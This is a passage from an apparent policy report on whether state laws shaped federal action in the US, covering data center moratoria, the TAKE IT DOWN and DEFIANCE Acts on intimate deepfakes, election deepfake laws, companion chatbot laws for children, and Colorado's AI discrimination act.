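Politicians seem to believe it mattered, and that belief may be enough to affect Congress. On November 17 a group of House Democrats and newly elected members held a press conference to urge passage of the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. One was Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which sets the terms on which bills reach the House floor. Patteson and Merino (2026) reported in *Daily on Energy* that Guthrie remained firmly opposed. The new House could plausibly hold hearings on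 a pause or vote on one. The bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

### What kind of AI policy this produces

Most residents who oppose data centers object to higher bills, water use, noise and the loss of land. A company can fix much of that by paying for its own power, recycling water and building farther from houses. If every local campaign won on these points, data centers would be better run, but companies would still train the same AI models in them and test them the same way. The House bill is a step toward that outcome. It is energy policy, and it involves AI only because AI uses so much energy.

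A ban on building data centers would also slow AI development, whatever its supporters' motives, because companies need more computing power to train larger models and serve more users. People who fear that AI is advancing faster than people can make it safe might welcome such a ban. A local ban does little to slow AI, since a company refused in Seattle can build in Quincy. A national ban would be much more effective, but companies could still use their existing data centers, improve their methods or build abroad. It would also restrict a center that stores hospital records much as it would one that trains the most powerful models.

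People worried about catastrophic risk from AI do not seem to have led these campaigns. In Seattle the organizers were mainly climate activists and socialists, with support from unions. Many of them also worried about AI itself, particularly lost jobs and surveillance, which speakers raised at the council meeting. After the vote, the network published a "People's AI Bill of Rights" that calls for a ban on facial recognition in consumer products and legal liability for chief executives whose products harm people. None of the proposals that Common Dreams describes would limit how powerful AI models may become. Progressive Secretary's *Tell Congress to pass the "Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* credits general progressive organizations, such as Demand Progress, with campaigning for the federal bill. Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, a form letter for supporters, argues mostly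 from concerns about water, energy bills and the climate.

The federal bill does address the wider concern, because its moratorium ends only when Congress acts on AI's dangers. Sanders also proposed the ban on superintelligence, so he connects the two causes even if most local campaigners don't. This could help advocates of AI safety rules, who have far fewer organized voters behind them than opponents of data centers do. But the two groups have different concerns, so once companies pay for their own electricity, many residents may stop campaigning, and Congress may feel it has dealt with AI.

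### Whether the local pauses influenced Congress

The clearest evidence comes from Pallone, who told Siegel that he called for a national moratorium in response to opposition in his central New Jersey district, where about half a dozen towns had recently imposed moratoria or rejected major projects. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat on the same committee who opposes a national moratorium, said Pallone had explained to her that "he's got local government sending him resolutions all the time". She had no obvious reason to exaggerate the towns' influence, and she was describing a conversation between colleagues, not a press release. Her account also counts against the low ratings that state legislators gave to formal appeals in Gollob and Leckrone's survey, because it suggests that frequent resolutions from a member's own district can influence that member.

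The timing fits local influence on Pallone better than on Sanders. Sanders called for a national pause in December 2025, before most of the local measures existed, so their spread can't explain his bill. More than 200 environmental groups, led by Food & Water Watch, had asked Congress for a national moratorium that same month.

The federal bills do not appear to borrow their text from the local moratoria. Seattle's and New York's pauses last for a fixed time while officials study land, water and power, but the pause in the Sanders bill would end only when a new AI law is enacted. The Ratepayer Protection Act follows the older federal practice of asking states to consider a standard.

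Higher electricity prices are the most serious rival explanation for Pallone's call for a moratorium. Utility bills in New Jersey rose by up to 20% in June 2025, which upset his voters and also gave the towns a reason to act. He would have heard about the bills even if no town had passed anything. But the towns' votes probably affected what he asked for, because a moratorium is a much less obvious response to high prices than a subsidy or a price rule. National campaigners are another shared cause of local and federal action. Food & Water Watch endorsed the Seattle campaign and hosted the November press conference at the Capitol.

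The Democratic leaders in both chambers come from New York. On July 14, the day Hochul signed the first statewide pause, Senator Chuck Schumer told union leaders that Senate Democrats "have not said, 'Don't build data centers.'" Representative Hakeem Jeffries had also declined to back a national moratorium. Local action can sway a member whose constituents strongly oppose data centers, but New York's example did not sway these two leaders, who also have to answer to unions and to colleagues from other states.

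## State laws on intimate deepfakes and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act

In 2019 Virginia made it a crime to spread intimate deepfakes, which show a real person naked or in a sexual act. Most other states passed their own laws over the next six years. In May 2025 President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made spreading these images a federal crime and required websites to remove them on request. This sequence is consistent with Congress having followed the states, but it is harder to determine why Congress acted.

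### The state laws

States could build on older laws against publishing real intimate images without consent. New Jersey made this a crime in 2004, and nearly every other state did the same over the next two decades. In 2019, Virginia legislators added a sentence to the state's existing law so that it also protected people whose pictures had been used to make fakes. That October, California instead gave victims a right to sue. Florida made it a crime to spread intimate deepfakes in 2022, and Texas and Minnesota did so in 2023.

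Some of these laws had large gaps. The 2023 Texas law covered fake videos but not still pictures, which are easier to make. Virginia prosecutors must prove that the person who published the images acted maliciously and meant to coerce, harass or intimidate, which is difficult if the person sold the images or says they were posted as a joke.

There is no agreed count of how many states had laws on intimate deepfakes when Trump signed the federal act in May 2025. The office of Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who sponsored the act, counted 20 states with laws explicitly covering intimate deepfakes in June 2024 and about 30 in January 2025. Other states acted that spring, so the total in May was probably in the thirties. Counts that include AI images of child abuse are higher. A year later IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described criminal rules on deepfakes in "almost every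 state".

### The votes in Congress

Cruz first introduced the bill in 2024 with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). The Senate passed it that December. House leaders added it to a year-end spending package but dropped it when they cut the package down, so it expired with that Congress.

The Senate passed the bill again on February 13, 2025, by unanimous consent, a procedure that needs no recorded vote but that any senator can block. The House followed on April 28 by 409 votes to 2, according to Legisletter's *S. 146*. The two votes against came from Republicans Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Eric Burlison of Missouri. Trump signed the bill on May 19.

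### What the act does

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images and requires platforms that host them to remove them. The crime covers both real images and "digital forgeries", the act's term for deepfakes that a reasonable person could not tell from genuine pictures.

To convict someone under the TAKE IT DOWN Act over a deepfake of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the person knowingly published it online without the subject's consent, and either meant to cause harm or did cause it. They must also show that the image isn't a matter of public concern, and that the subject hadn't voluntarily exposed the same thing in a public or commercial setting. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. If the subject is a minor, prosecutors must prove that the publisher wanted to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually.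 They don't have to prove a lack of consent or any harm, and the maximum is three years. The Act also makes it a crime to threaten to publish a deepfake to frighten or extort someone, but it doesn't criminalize making one and keeping it private.

The removal duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly host what their users post, and to sites that regularly publish nonconsensual images. It doesn't apply to email or internet providers. Congress gave platforms a year to set up a process for removal requests. A valid request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a statement that the person believes in good faith that it is not consensual. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours of receiving the request and make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows about.

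The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, enforces the removal duty and can seek fines. The act does not give victims a right to sue the platform or the person who made the image, but a court must order anyone convicted of publishing an image to compensate the victim.

The act does not preempt state laws on intimate deepfakes. Congress specified that nothing in the criminal part limits any other relevant law, so Virginia can still prosecute under its own statute, and other states can punish conduct that the federal act does not cover, such as making a deepfake without publishing it.

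States could not easily have imposed the removal requirement themselves. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from most liability under state law for what their users post, so a state could jail the person who posted an image and still have trouble making the website delete it.

### Enforcement so far

The act's criminal provisions took effect immediately. James Strahler, an Ohio man, became the first person convicted under them when he pleaded guilty in April 2026. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reported that he had used more than 100 AI models to make over 700 images, and that experts warn such cases are getting harder to prosecute. He received 15 years in prison, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The act allows only two or three years for each offense, so most of his sentence probably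 came from his other crimes, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child abuse, which could have sent him to prison for a long time without the act.

The FTC (2026) announced that it began enforcing the removal duty on May 19, 2026, and opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore their requests. It had already sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X. It then warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. The FTC told them that they appeared to have no removal process and that each violation could cost up to $53,088. In September, the commission's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how to file a complaint.

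The removal duty is weak against nudify companies. If a company's tool gives the picture only to the user who asked for it, the company may have nothing on its site to take down, and the federal act does not ban the tool itself. Minnesota has since tried to ban such tools, and in July 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law. Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, called nudify apps harmful but thought the ban was so broad that it was clearly unconstitutional.

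### The speech objections

Free-speech groups objected mostly to the removal duty. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and others warned in 2025 that platforms would delete lawful pictures, because they could be fined for wrongly refusing a request but had legal protection if they wrongly removed a picture in good faith. The act sets no penalty for a false request and gives the person who posted the picture no right to appeal. Its exception for matters of public concern applies to the crime but not to removal, so a politician could ask a site to take down a newsworthy photo. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a victims' group that had campaigned for years for a federal criminal law, shared these worries.

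Critics also feared political enforcement. Trump, whose appointees lead the FTC, gave them some grounds when he told Congress in March 2025 that he would "use that bill for myself, too".

Supporters reply that an image can spread to hundreds of sites within days, so a slow process would do little for the victim. Even a false request must be signed, and the FTC can act only if a platform fails to comply "reasonably", so platforms can reject requests that are obviously bogus. Copyright law has relied on similar removal requests since 1998, but it also lets the person who posted the material object and allows lawsuits over knowingly false requests, which supports the critics' case.

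The act's criminal provisions are more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than its 48-hour removal rule. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* notes that speech on matters of public concern generally gets more constitutional protection than speech on private matters, and Congress excluded matters of public concern from the offenses involving adults. In 2019 and 2020, the highest courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota also upheld state laws against publishing real intimate images. No state had tested anything like the removal rule before the act.

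### The DEFIANCE Act

The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page that tracks members' positions, the person depicted could sue anyone who knowingly made or spread the deepfake without consent, anyone who asked for and received a copy, and anyone who kept one to pass it on. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake is connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment, and victims would have ten years to sue. State laws that protect victims at least as well would remain in force.

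| | Virginia, 2019 | California, 2019 | TAKE IT DOWN Act | DEFIANCE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | State prosecutors | The victim | Federal prosecutors, and the FTC against platforms | The victim |
| Most the offender faces | 12 months in jail | $150,000 in set damages if malicious | 2 years in prison, or 3 if the victim is a minor | $250,000 in set damages, and possibly more |
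| Must platforms remove images? | No | No | Yes, within 48 hours | No |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | In force | Passed by the Senate only |

The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill in July 2024, but the House didn't vote on it. Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call that the Senate passed the current version by unanimous consent on January 13, 2026, after an outcry over AI-generated images. Many of those images came from Grok, xAI's chatbot, which users had asked to undress women in photos. Garcia reported in *Paris Hilton joins forces with AOC to push for new law* that House Speaker Mike Johnson supported the bill. Its lead sponsors in the House are Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat, and Laurel Lee, a Republican.

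It has been stuck in the House ever since. Four people working on the bill told Politico that Republican leaders didn't want to give Ocasio-Cortez a victory before a possible run for president in 2028, according to Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026). Jim Jordan, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, called the bill very important but had no committee action planned. The four sources were anonymous and had a reason to blame the other party, but Lee, a Republican, also said she was increasingly concerned about the delay and that the presidential speculation should not block a vote.

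Objections on the merits explain the delay less well. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, argued in 2024 that the earlier version could expose platforms to many lawsuits even if they tried to remove deepfakes. But several groups that care about online speech support the bill because it targets the people who make and share the images. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* urges supporters to call House leaders and presents the bill as a model for AI law. OpenAI also supports the bill.

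The celebrity Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on November 17 to ask for a vote, CBS News reported in *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). The House had not voted by December 2. If it doesn't vote before the new Congress begins in January, sponsors will have to start again without Richard Durbin, their main Senate sponsor, who is retiring. But Democratic leaders in the House will have no reason to deny Ocasio-Cortez a win, and the Senate has now passed the idea twice without objection.

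### Election deepfakes

States also moved early on deepfakes meant to mislead voters. In 2019, the same year as Virginia's law, Texas made it a crime to publish a deceptive deepfake video to hurt a candidate within 30 days of an election. By the end of 2025, 28 states had rules on election deepfakes, nearly as many as had acted on intimate deepfakes when the federal act passed.

Some of these laws have failed in court. California passed two in 2024, one against distributing deceptive election deepfakes and one requiring large platforms to block or label them. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down both laws, the first because it violated the First Amendment and the second because it conflicted with Section 230.

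Congress has not passed its own version. Klobuchar introduced the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act in 2023 with Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and a Senate committee approved it 9–2 in May 2024. Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader, voted against it. The bill never got a floor vote, and the version she introduced in 2025 has also stalled.

Klobuchar was a lead sponsor of both this bill and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so a lack of interest or bipartisan support can't explain why only the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed. Courts give political speech their strongest protection, and a parody of a candidate is political speech, while a fake nude of a schoolgirl is not. Politicians also expect an election law to both restrict and protect them. Whatever the reason, dozens of state laws were not enough to get the election bill through the Senate.

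### Did the states cause the federal act?

States passed laws on intimate deepfakes well before Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but Congress already knew about deepfakes. In December 2018, before any state had a law on deepfakes, Senator Ben Sasse, a Nebraska Republican, introduced a bill against malicious ones.

Virginia's law and the TAKE IT DOWN Act both identify the victim by "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic". Congress had already used those words in a 1996 child pornography law, and Virginia's drafters seem to have taken them from there. The TAKE IT DOWN Act adds the example of "a unique birthmark", which is in the 1996 law but not in Virginia's. Matching wording in state and federal laws can therefore mean that the state copied Congress.

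Most of the act's other wording also has a federal source. Its definition of an intimate image comes directly from a 2022 federal law that lets people sue over real images, and its list of exceptions largely follows that law's order. Its definition of a digital forgery closely resembles the one in the first DEFIANCE Act, which senators had introduced five months earlier. The wording most likely to have come from the states is the exception for anything a person voluntarily exposed "in a public or commercial setting". Illinois's 2014 law on real images had a very similar exception. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, had written a model statute for the states and also advised members of Congress, so Illinois and Congress may both have gotten the wording from her.

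When Cruz announced the bill, his office said that state laws differed in the crimes and penalties they set, and that prosecution was uneven. But Cruz talked more about Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old from Texas. In October 2023 a classmate used AI to make fake nudes of her, and they stayed on Snapchat for months until the senator's office contacted the company. She complained that nobody would take the pictures down, which is the problem the 48-hour rule addresses.

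The strongest rival explanation is the influence of victims like Berry, who campaigned at both the state and federal levels. Francesca Mani, a New Jersey student who was also 14 when boys at her school made deepfakes of girls there, lobbied Congress and her state's legislature. New Jersey's governor signed a deepfake law in April 2025, the month the House passed the federal bill, and her campaign may have helped bring about both laws. In January 2024, fake images of the singer Taylor Swift drew tens of millions of views on X, and senators introduced the first DEFIANCE Act within days.

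Melania Trump held her first public event for the bill in March 2025, after the Senate had passed it twice, so her support does not explain its origins. She may well have sped it through the House, where it had died a few months earlier, and made it easier for Republicans to vote for a new rule on technology companies. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson credited her when enforcement began. Cruz had also become chair of the Senate committee that handled the bill.

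The act faced almost no organized opposition from industry, and Meta, Snap and TikTok endorsed it. The large platforms already banned these images and had staff handling removal requests, so the duty added little work, and the act protects them from liability if they remove too much. The act gave companies no relief from state laws, so DeShazo and Freeman's argument that companies ask Congress for such relief doesn't fit here.

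The history of laws on real intimate images is the best evidence that the states did not play a large role. By the start of 2025, 49 states had made it a crime to publish such images without consent. Members of Congress had proposed making this a federal crime since 2016, but every proposal had failed. Congress did so only when deepfakes of teenagers made the subject urgent, and the same act covered real and fake images. If the number of state laws had been driving Congress, it should have acted on real images years earlier.

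The states probably made the vote easier. By 2025, a member of Congress could support the bill's criminal provisions knowing that legislatures run by both parties had passed similar laws and that several state supreme courts had upheld them. That may help explain why only two House members voted no, though it doesn't explain why the bill reached the floor that spring.

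## State laws on companion chatbots and children

A companion chatbot is an AI program that people talk to for company. Some apps, such as Character.AI, offer invented friends, fictional characters and romantic partners. A general assistant such as ChatGPT can fill the same role if a lonely user regularly confides in it. New York and California regulated companion chatbots in 2025, and members of Congress introduced several bills on them within months. States had a head start of almost six years on intimate deepfakes. The gap is much shorter for companion chatbots, so it is harder to tell whether Congress followed the states or reacted to the same news.

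### The lawsuits

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as their son's "suicide coach." The same month, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta blamed "erroneous and inconsistent" notes in the document, according to Semafor's *Uncommon bonds*, and later removed it.

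Families have mostly sued under ordinary consumer law. According to Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, they usually claim that the chatbot is a defective product, that the company failed to warn users or test it properly, and that it marketed the chatbot as safe for children. If judges accept these claims, they could set safety standards before any legislature does. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) suggested that this prospect could pressure Congress to act first.

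The parents also became campaigners. Raine's father and Garcia testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, and bereaved parents have attended most of the important federal events on chatbots since then.

### New York's and California's laws

New York enacted its rules in a budget bill in May 2025, and they took effect that November. California's legislature passed SB 243 by 59–1 in the Assembly and 33–3 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025). Governor Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025. The table compares the two texts, from AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025).

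| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot isn't human | To every user, at the start of a chat (once a day is enough) and every three hours | To anyone a chatbot could reasonably mislead, and always to users the company knows are minors |
| Reminder to take a break | None | Every three hours, for known minors |
| If a user mentions suicide or self-harm | The company must detect it and refer the user to a crisis service | The same referral, plus a published protocol to stop the chatbot from producing such content |
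| Sexual content | No rule | Reasonable measures to keep it from known minors |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Anyone injured can sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater |

If a 15-year-old in New York chats with a companion chatbot from noon until 7 p.m., the company must tell her at noon, 3 p.m. and 6 p.m. that she is not talking to a person. In California, she would get the reminders at 3 p.m. and 6 p.m., with advice to take a break, but only if the company knew her age. An adult in California might get no notice if the chatbot was obviously a machine.

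The laws also define companion chatbots differently. New York covers a system only if it remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts products "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. California covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and exempts a business tool only if people use it for nothing else. OpenAI could therefore argue that New York's law doesn't cover ChatGPT, the product in the Raine case, but this would be much harder to argue in California.

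The penalties also differ. A company that ran a companion chatbot in New York for 30 days without a self-harm protocol could owe $450,000, which would go to a state suicide prevention fund. In California, the money goes to the injured person, who can also recover attorney's fees. Damages of $1,000 would do little to deter a company, but a family that lost a child could claim far more in actual damages.

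Nobody knows yet how well either law works. Until July 2027, California companies don't have to report how often they refer users to crisis services, so Congress has been writing its bills without that evidence.

### The 2026 wave

State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose 2026), a paper for a technology-policy think tank. Far fewer became law. Oregon's legislature passed SB 1546 in March, and California's governor signed several more chatbot bills in September.

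Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* traced the spread of one text through bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six were structured much like Oregon's, with similar changes that favored companies. Five exempted chatbots built into another service, which could leave out popular products from Meta and Google. All six limited lawsuits, and the strictest limits let only the attorney general enforce the law. The bills also narrowed when a company had to treat a user as a child. Arizona's rules for children, for instance, applied only to minors with accounts, so a child using a free chatbot without logging in would get no extra protection.

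Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. A lobbyist for Chamber of Progress, a trade group that includes Google, said he had not seen a model bill but that Google had been consistent about what it wanted. In September, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were trying to get some of their key products exempted. State chatbot laws can therefore spread partly because companies prefer them to the alternatives. This differs from the imitation and learning that Shipan and Volden studied.

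### Five federal bills

Members of Congress have proposed at least a dozen chatbot bills, and the table lists the five that have drawn the most attention. An asterisk marks a rule that New York or California already had in some form.

| Bill and lead sponsors | Age checks | Main rules for minors | Enforcement | Furthest step reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAT Act (Husted; version 2.0 with Kim) | Required | No simulated romance; no posing as a human*; crisis protocols* | FTC and states | Introduced September 2025; version 2.0 in July 2026 |
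| GUARD Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Required for all users | Ban on AI companions; notice that the chatbot isn't human* | Criminal penalties of up to $100,000 per offense | Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously, April 30, 2026 |
| SAFE BOTs Act (Houchin) | Not explicitly required | Notice that the chatbot is an AI*; crisis-line information*; break reminder after three hours* | FTC and states | Passed the House inside the KIDS Act, June 29, 2026 |
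| Youth AI Privacy Act (Markey) | Applies when the company knows the user is a minor | No advertising; 30-day limit on the chatbot's memory | FTC and states | Commerce Committee approved it, August 5, 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act (Cruz, Schatz) | Parental consent required | Family accounts; crisis referral*, with notice to parents | FTC | Commerce Committee approved it, August 5, 2026 |

None of the five appears to have become law by early December 2026, and those that don't pass will expire in January.

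The bills differ on who decides whether a child may use a companion chatbot. The GUARD Act would prohibit it, while the CHATBOT Act would leave the choice to parents. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* that parents could also limit the time their children spend and turn off push notifications. The SAFE BOTs Act would let children use chatbots with warnings, which is closest to what New York and California require.

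Committees weakened some of the bills. The Senate Commerce Committee removed individuals' right to sue from the Youth AI Privacy Act, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). The bill originally directed the FTC to limit how long a chatbot could use a child's personal data. The committee replaced that with the 30-day default, which parents can extend, as Casper explained in *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (2026).

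Only the House has voted on text about state law. In March the Energy and Commerce Committee approved, on a party-line vote, an earlier version of the KIDS Act that overrode state rules. In June the committee's leaders agreed to let states pass stricter laws, and the bill then passed the House 267–117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Pallone, who negotiated the change for the Democrats, called the bill "a floor, not the ceiling." Steptoe usually notes when a federal AI bill overrides state law, but in August it did not say that any of the four Senate bills would.

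### Blackburn's price for limiting state laws

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has tied child safety to preemption since July 2025. She agreed to a shorter, narrower moratorium on state AI laws but withdrew her support on the Senate floor a day later, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. She said Congress first had to pass protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which she sponsors. KOSA would give online platforms, including social media, a "duty of care" to take reasonable steps to prevent harms such as eating disorders and suicide.

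The White House later accepted much of that argument. President Trump's December 2025 order exempted child-safety laws from the federal override it proposed. Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026) reported that by June 2026, the administration was offering to support KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age checks in return for a block on state AI laws. The administration negotiated mainly with Blackburn. According to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026), no serious preemption bill could advance without protections for children.

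The trade was hard to complete. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that child-safety groups were uncomfortable with overriding state laws and that White House officials disagreed about how much to override. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who also supports KOSA, saw no need to tie it to what she called "bad AI policy." The House had left preemption of state AI laws out of its KIDS Act, according to Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval*. Duball's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (2026) reported that Trump met Blackburn and Cruz about a combined package on July 20, when the two chambers had only 33 shared working days left in the year.

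State officials also lobbied Congress directly. *Texas Lawmakers Demand GOP Fight for Stronger Child Protections Against AI* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a bipartisan group of 20 Texas state senators wrote to their two U.S. senators, Ted Cruz and John Cornyn, that the House bill was too weak. They asked for a duty of care and "balanced preemption language." Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, which approved KOSA in August. KOSA had 75 cosponsors, so the letter was hardly necessary, but it was more targeted than most memorials because it named a bill and went to the senator who could schedule it.

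State AI laws gave Blackburn much of her bargaining power. The technology industry needs a federal bill to get relief from them, so she could ask for child protections in exchange. This resembles DeShazo and Freeman's argument about companies seeking a single federal rule, except that the laws the industry most wants gone are not mainly about chatbots or children.

### Objections to the chatbot bills

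Civil-liberties groups object first to age checks. The KIDS Act doesn't explicitly require them, but it protects users whom a platform knows to be minors. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said platforms would try to avoid liability by collecting driver's licenses, passports or face scans, Roll Call reported. Adults would then have to give up their anonymity too. Losing anonymity matters more with chatbots than with many websites because people discuss their health and marriages with chatbots. The GUARD Act raises the problem most directly because it would require age checks for everybody.

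SB 243 avoids age checks by applying its special rules only to users the company knows are minors, but this gives companies a reason not to ask users' ages. New York avoids that problem by requiring companies to give every user the same notices and crisis referrals. This is probably the better approach for those protections, since an adult in crisis needs a hotline as much as a child does. It can't work for a rule that treats children differently, such as a ban on companion chatbots for minors, because a company can't comply without knowing which users are children.

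The second objection concerns free speech. Courts have blocked many state laws on children's online safety under the First Amendment, and Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) called the CHATBOT Act an early test of whether Congress could do better. Supporters point to a 2025 Supreme Court decision that upheld a Texas age-check law for pornography sites. That precedent gives them limited support, because minors have a right to most of what a chatbot can discuss but no right to pornography. Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case declined to hold, at that early stage, that it was.

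Others doubt that the bills would help. Ambrose argues that legislators are copying rules that failed for social media, and prefers transparency and better parental controls. But parental controls have critics too. Mullin's *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (2026) objects to the family accounts in the Cruz bill. According to Casper, CCIA, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, complained that the Senate bills would replace parents' judgment with federal mandates. The parents who lost children might reply that they could not use their judgment because they did not know what the chatbots were saying.

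Some child-safety advocates, such as Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, worry instead that weak state laws would let legislators feel they had fixed the problem while children remained unprotected, as Hiner told Transformer. His concern extends Edelman's point about reassurance to laws that impose some duties. Under the CHATBOT Act, for example, a child could continue the same conversation after a crisis referral.

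### State influence or the same news

Garcia's lawsuit came first, followed by the state bills and then the federal ones. New York's bill dates from January 2025 and became law that May. SB 243 was also public months before Senator Jon Husted of Ohio introduced the CHAT Act in September. Hawley introduced the GUARD Act on October 28, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 243.

The wording of the bills shows more influence. New York, California and the drafters of the SAFE BOTs Act all chose three hours as the interval between reminders, though nothing about the technology makes that the right interval. The GUARD Act as introduced also covers chatbots that provide "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs," which appears word for word in SB 243's definition. The rest of the GUARD Act's definition closely follows the CHAT Act's. Hawley's staff seem to have drawn on both texts, or on a source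 that had already combined them.

Some of the borrowing may have come through companies and advocates. The Conversational AI Services Act, a House bill from Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks of Iowa, includes the three-hour reminder, a ban on rewards that keep children chatting and a self-harm protocol. It covers "minor account holders," much as Arizona's bill did. In *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America*, Google asks Congress to ban such rewards and require a similar protocol. Advocates have a model text called the *People-First Chatbot Bill*, and Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina introduced a People-First Chatbot Act. Companies and advocates each appear to be taking the same proposals to state legislatures and Congress.

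Federal sponsors rarely credit the states when they explain their bills. Parents stood beside Hawley when he introduced the GUARD Act (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). Medill (2026) described the bill as a response to children whom chatbots had groomed or driven to suicide. At the August committee meeting, Cruz thanked the parents in the room (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*). He cited the Texas pornography law in support of a different bill, but did not mention New York's or California's chatbot law. The Texas law has survived the Supreme Court, which makes it a better argument than two untested laws from states run by Democrats.

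The lawsuits and press coverage are a very strong rival explanation to state influence. They reached lawmakers in Sacramento, Albany and Washington at about the same time, and the same parents lobbied in more than one of those places. The sponsors' home states are also evidence against state influence. If state laws had pushed members of Congress to act, as legalization did with marijuana, senators from New York and California would be expected to have led. Instead, the lead sponsors of the four Senate bills came from Ohio, New Jersey, Missouri, Connecticut, Massachusetts, Texas and Hawaii. But this pattern is not strong, because Adam Schiff of California helped introduce Cruz's bill and Representative Michael Lawler of New York sponsored the House version of the CHAT Act.

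Congress would very likely have taken up chatbots in 2025 even if no state had acted. The state laws probably changed the content of the bills, and they certainly changed the argument over preemption, since Pallone could hardly have insisted on protecting stronger state laws if none had existed.

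## Colorado's discrimination law and the attempts to bar state AI laws

Blackburn could ask for something in return because technology companies and their allies badly wanted relief from state AI laws. Their favorite example of a bad state law was Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, a 2024 law on discrimination by AI in areas such as hiring and lending. Although it never took effect, it helped provoke a campaign to stop the states from regulating AI at all. That campaign got a vote on the Senate floor, which no bill on AI discrimination has had.

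### What the Colorado act required

The act covered "high-risk" systems, which make or heavily influence important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or medical treatment. Legislators wanted to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which software puts people at a disadvantage because of their race, sex, age or another protected trait. Most such discrimination was already illegal, but rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved, let alone how it treated other people. The act therefore required companies to check their own systems for discrimination.

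The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) required both developers, who make AI systems, and deployers, who use them, to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. If a Denver hospital had bought software to rank job applicants, for example, the developer would have had to give the hospital enough information to assess the software's risks. The hospital would have had to run a risk-management program, assess those risks and review the system every year. If the software had rejected a nurse, the hospital would also have had to tell her that AI had played a part, let her correct wrong personal data, and offer her an appeal to a human if that was technically feasible. If the hospital had found that the software marked down applicants over 50, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

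A company that took the listed steps was legally presumed to have used reasonable care. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so the nurse could not have sued under it. Banks and insurers that already followed comparable rules counted as complying.

### Signed "with reservations"

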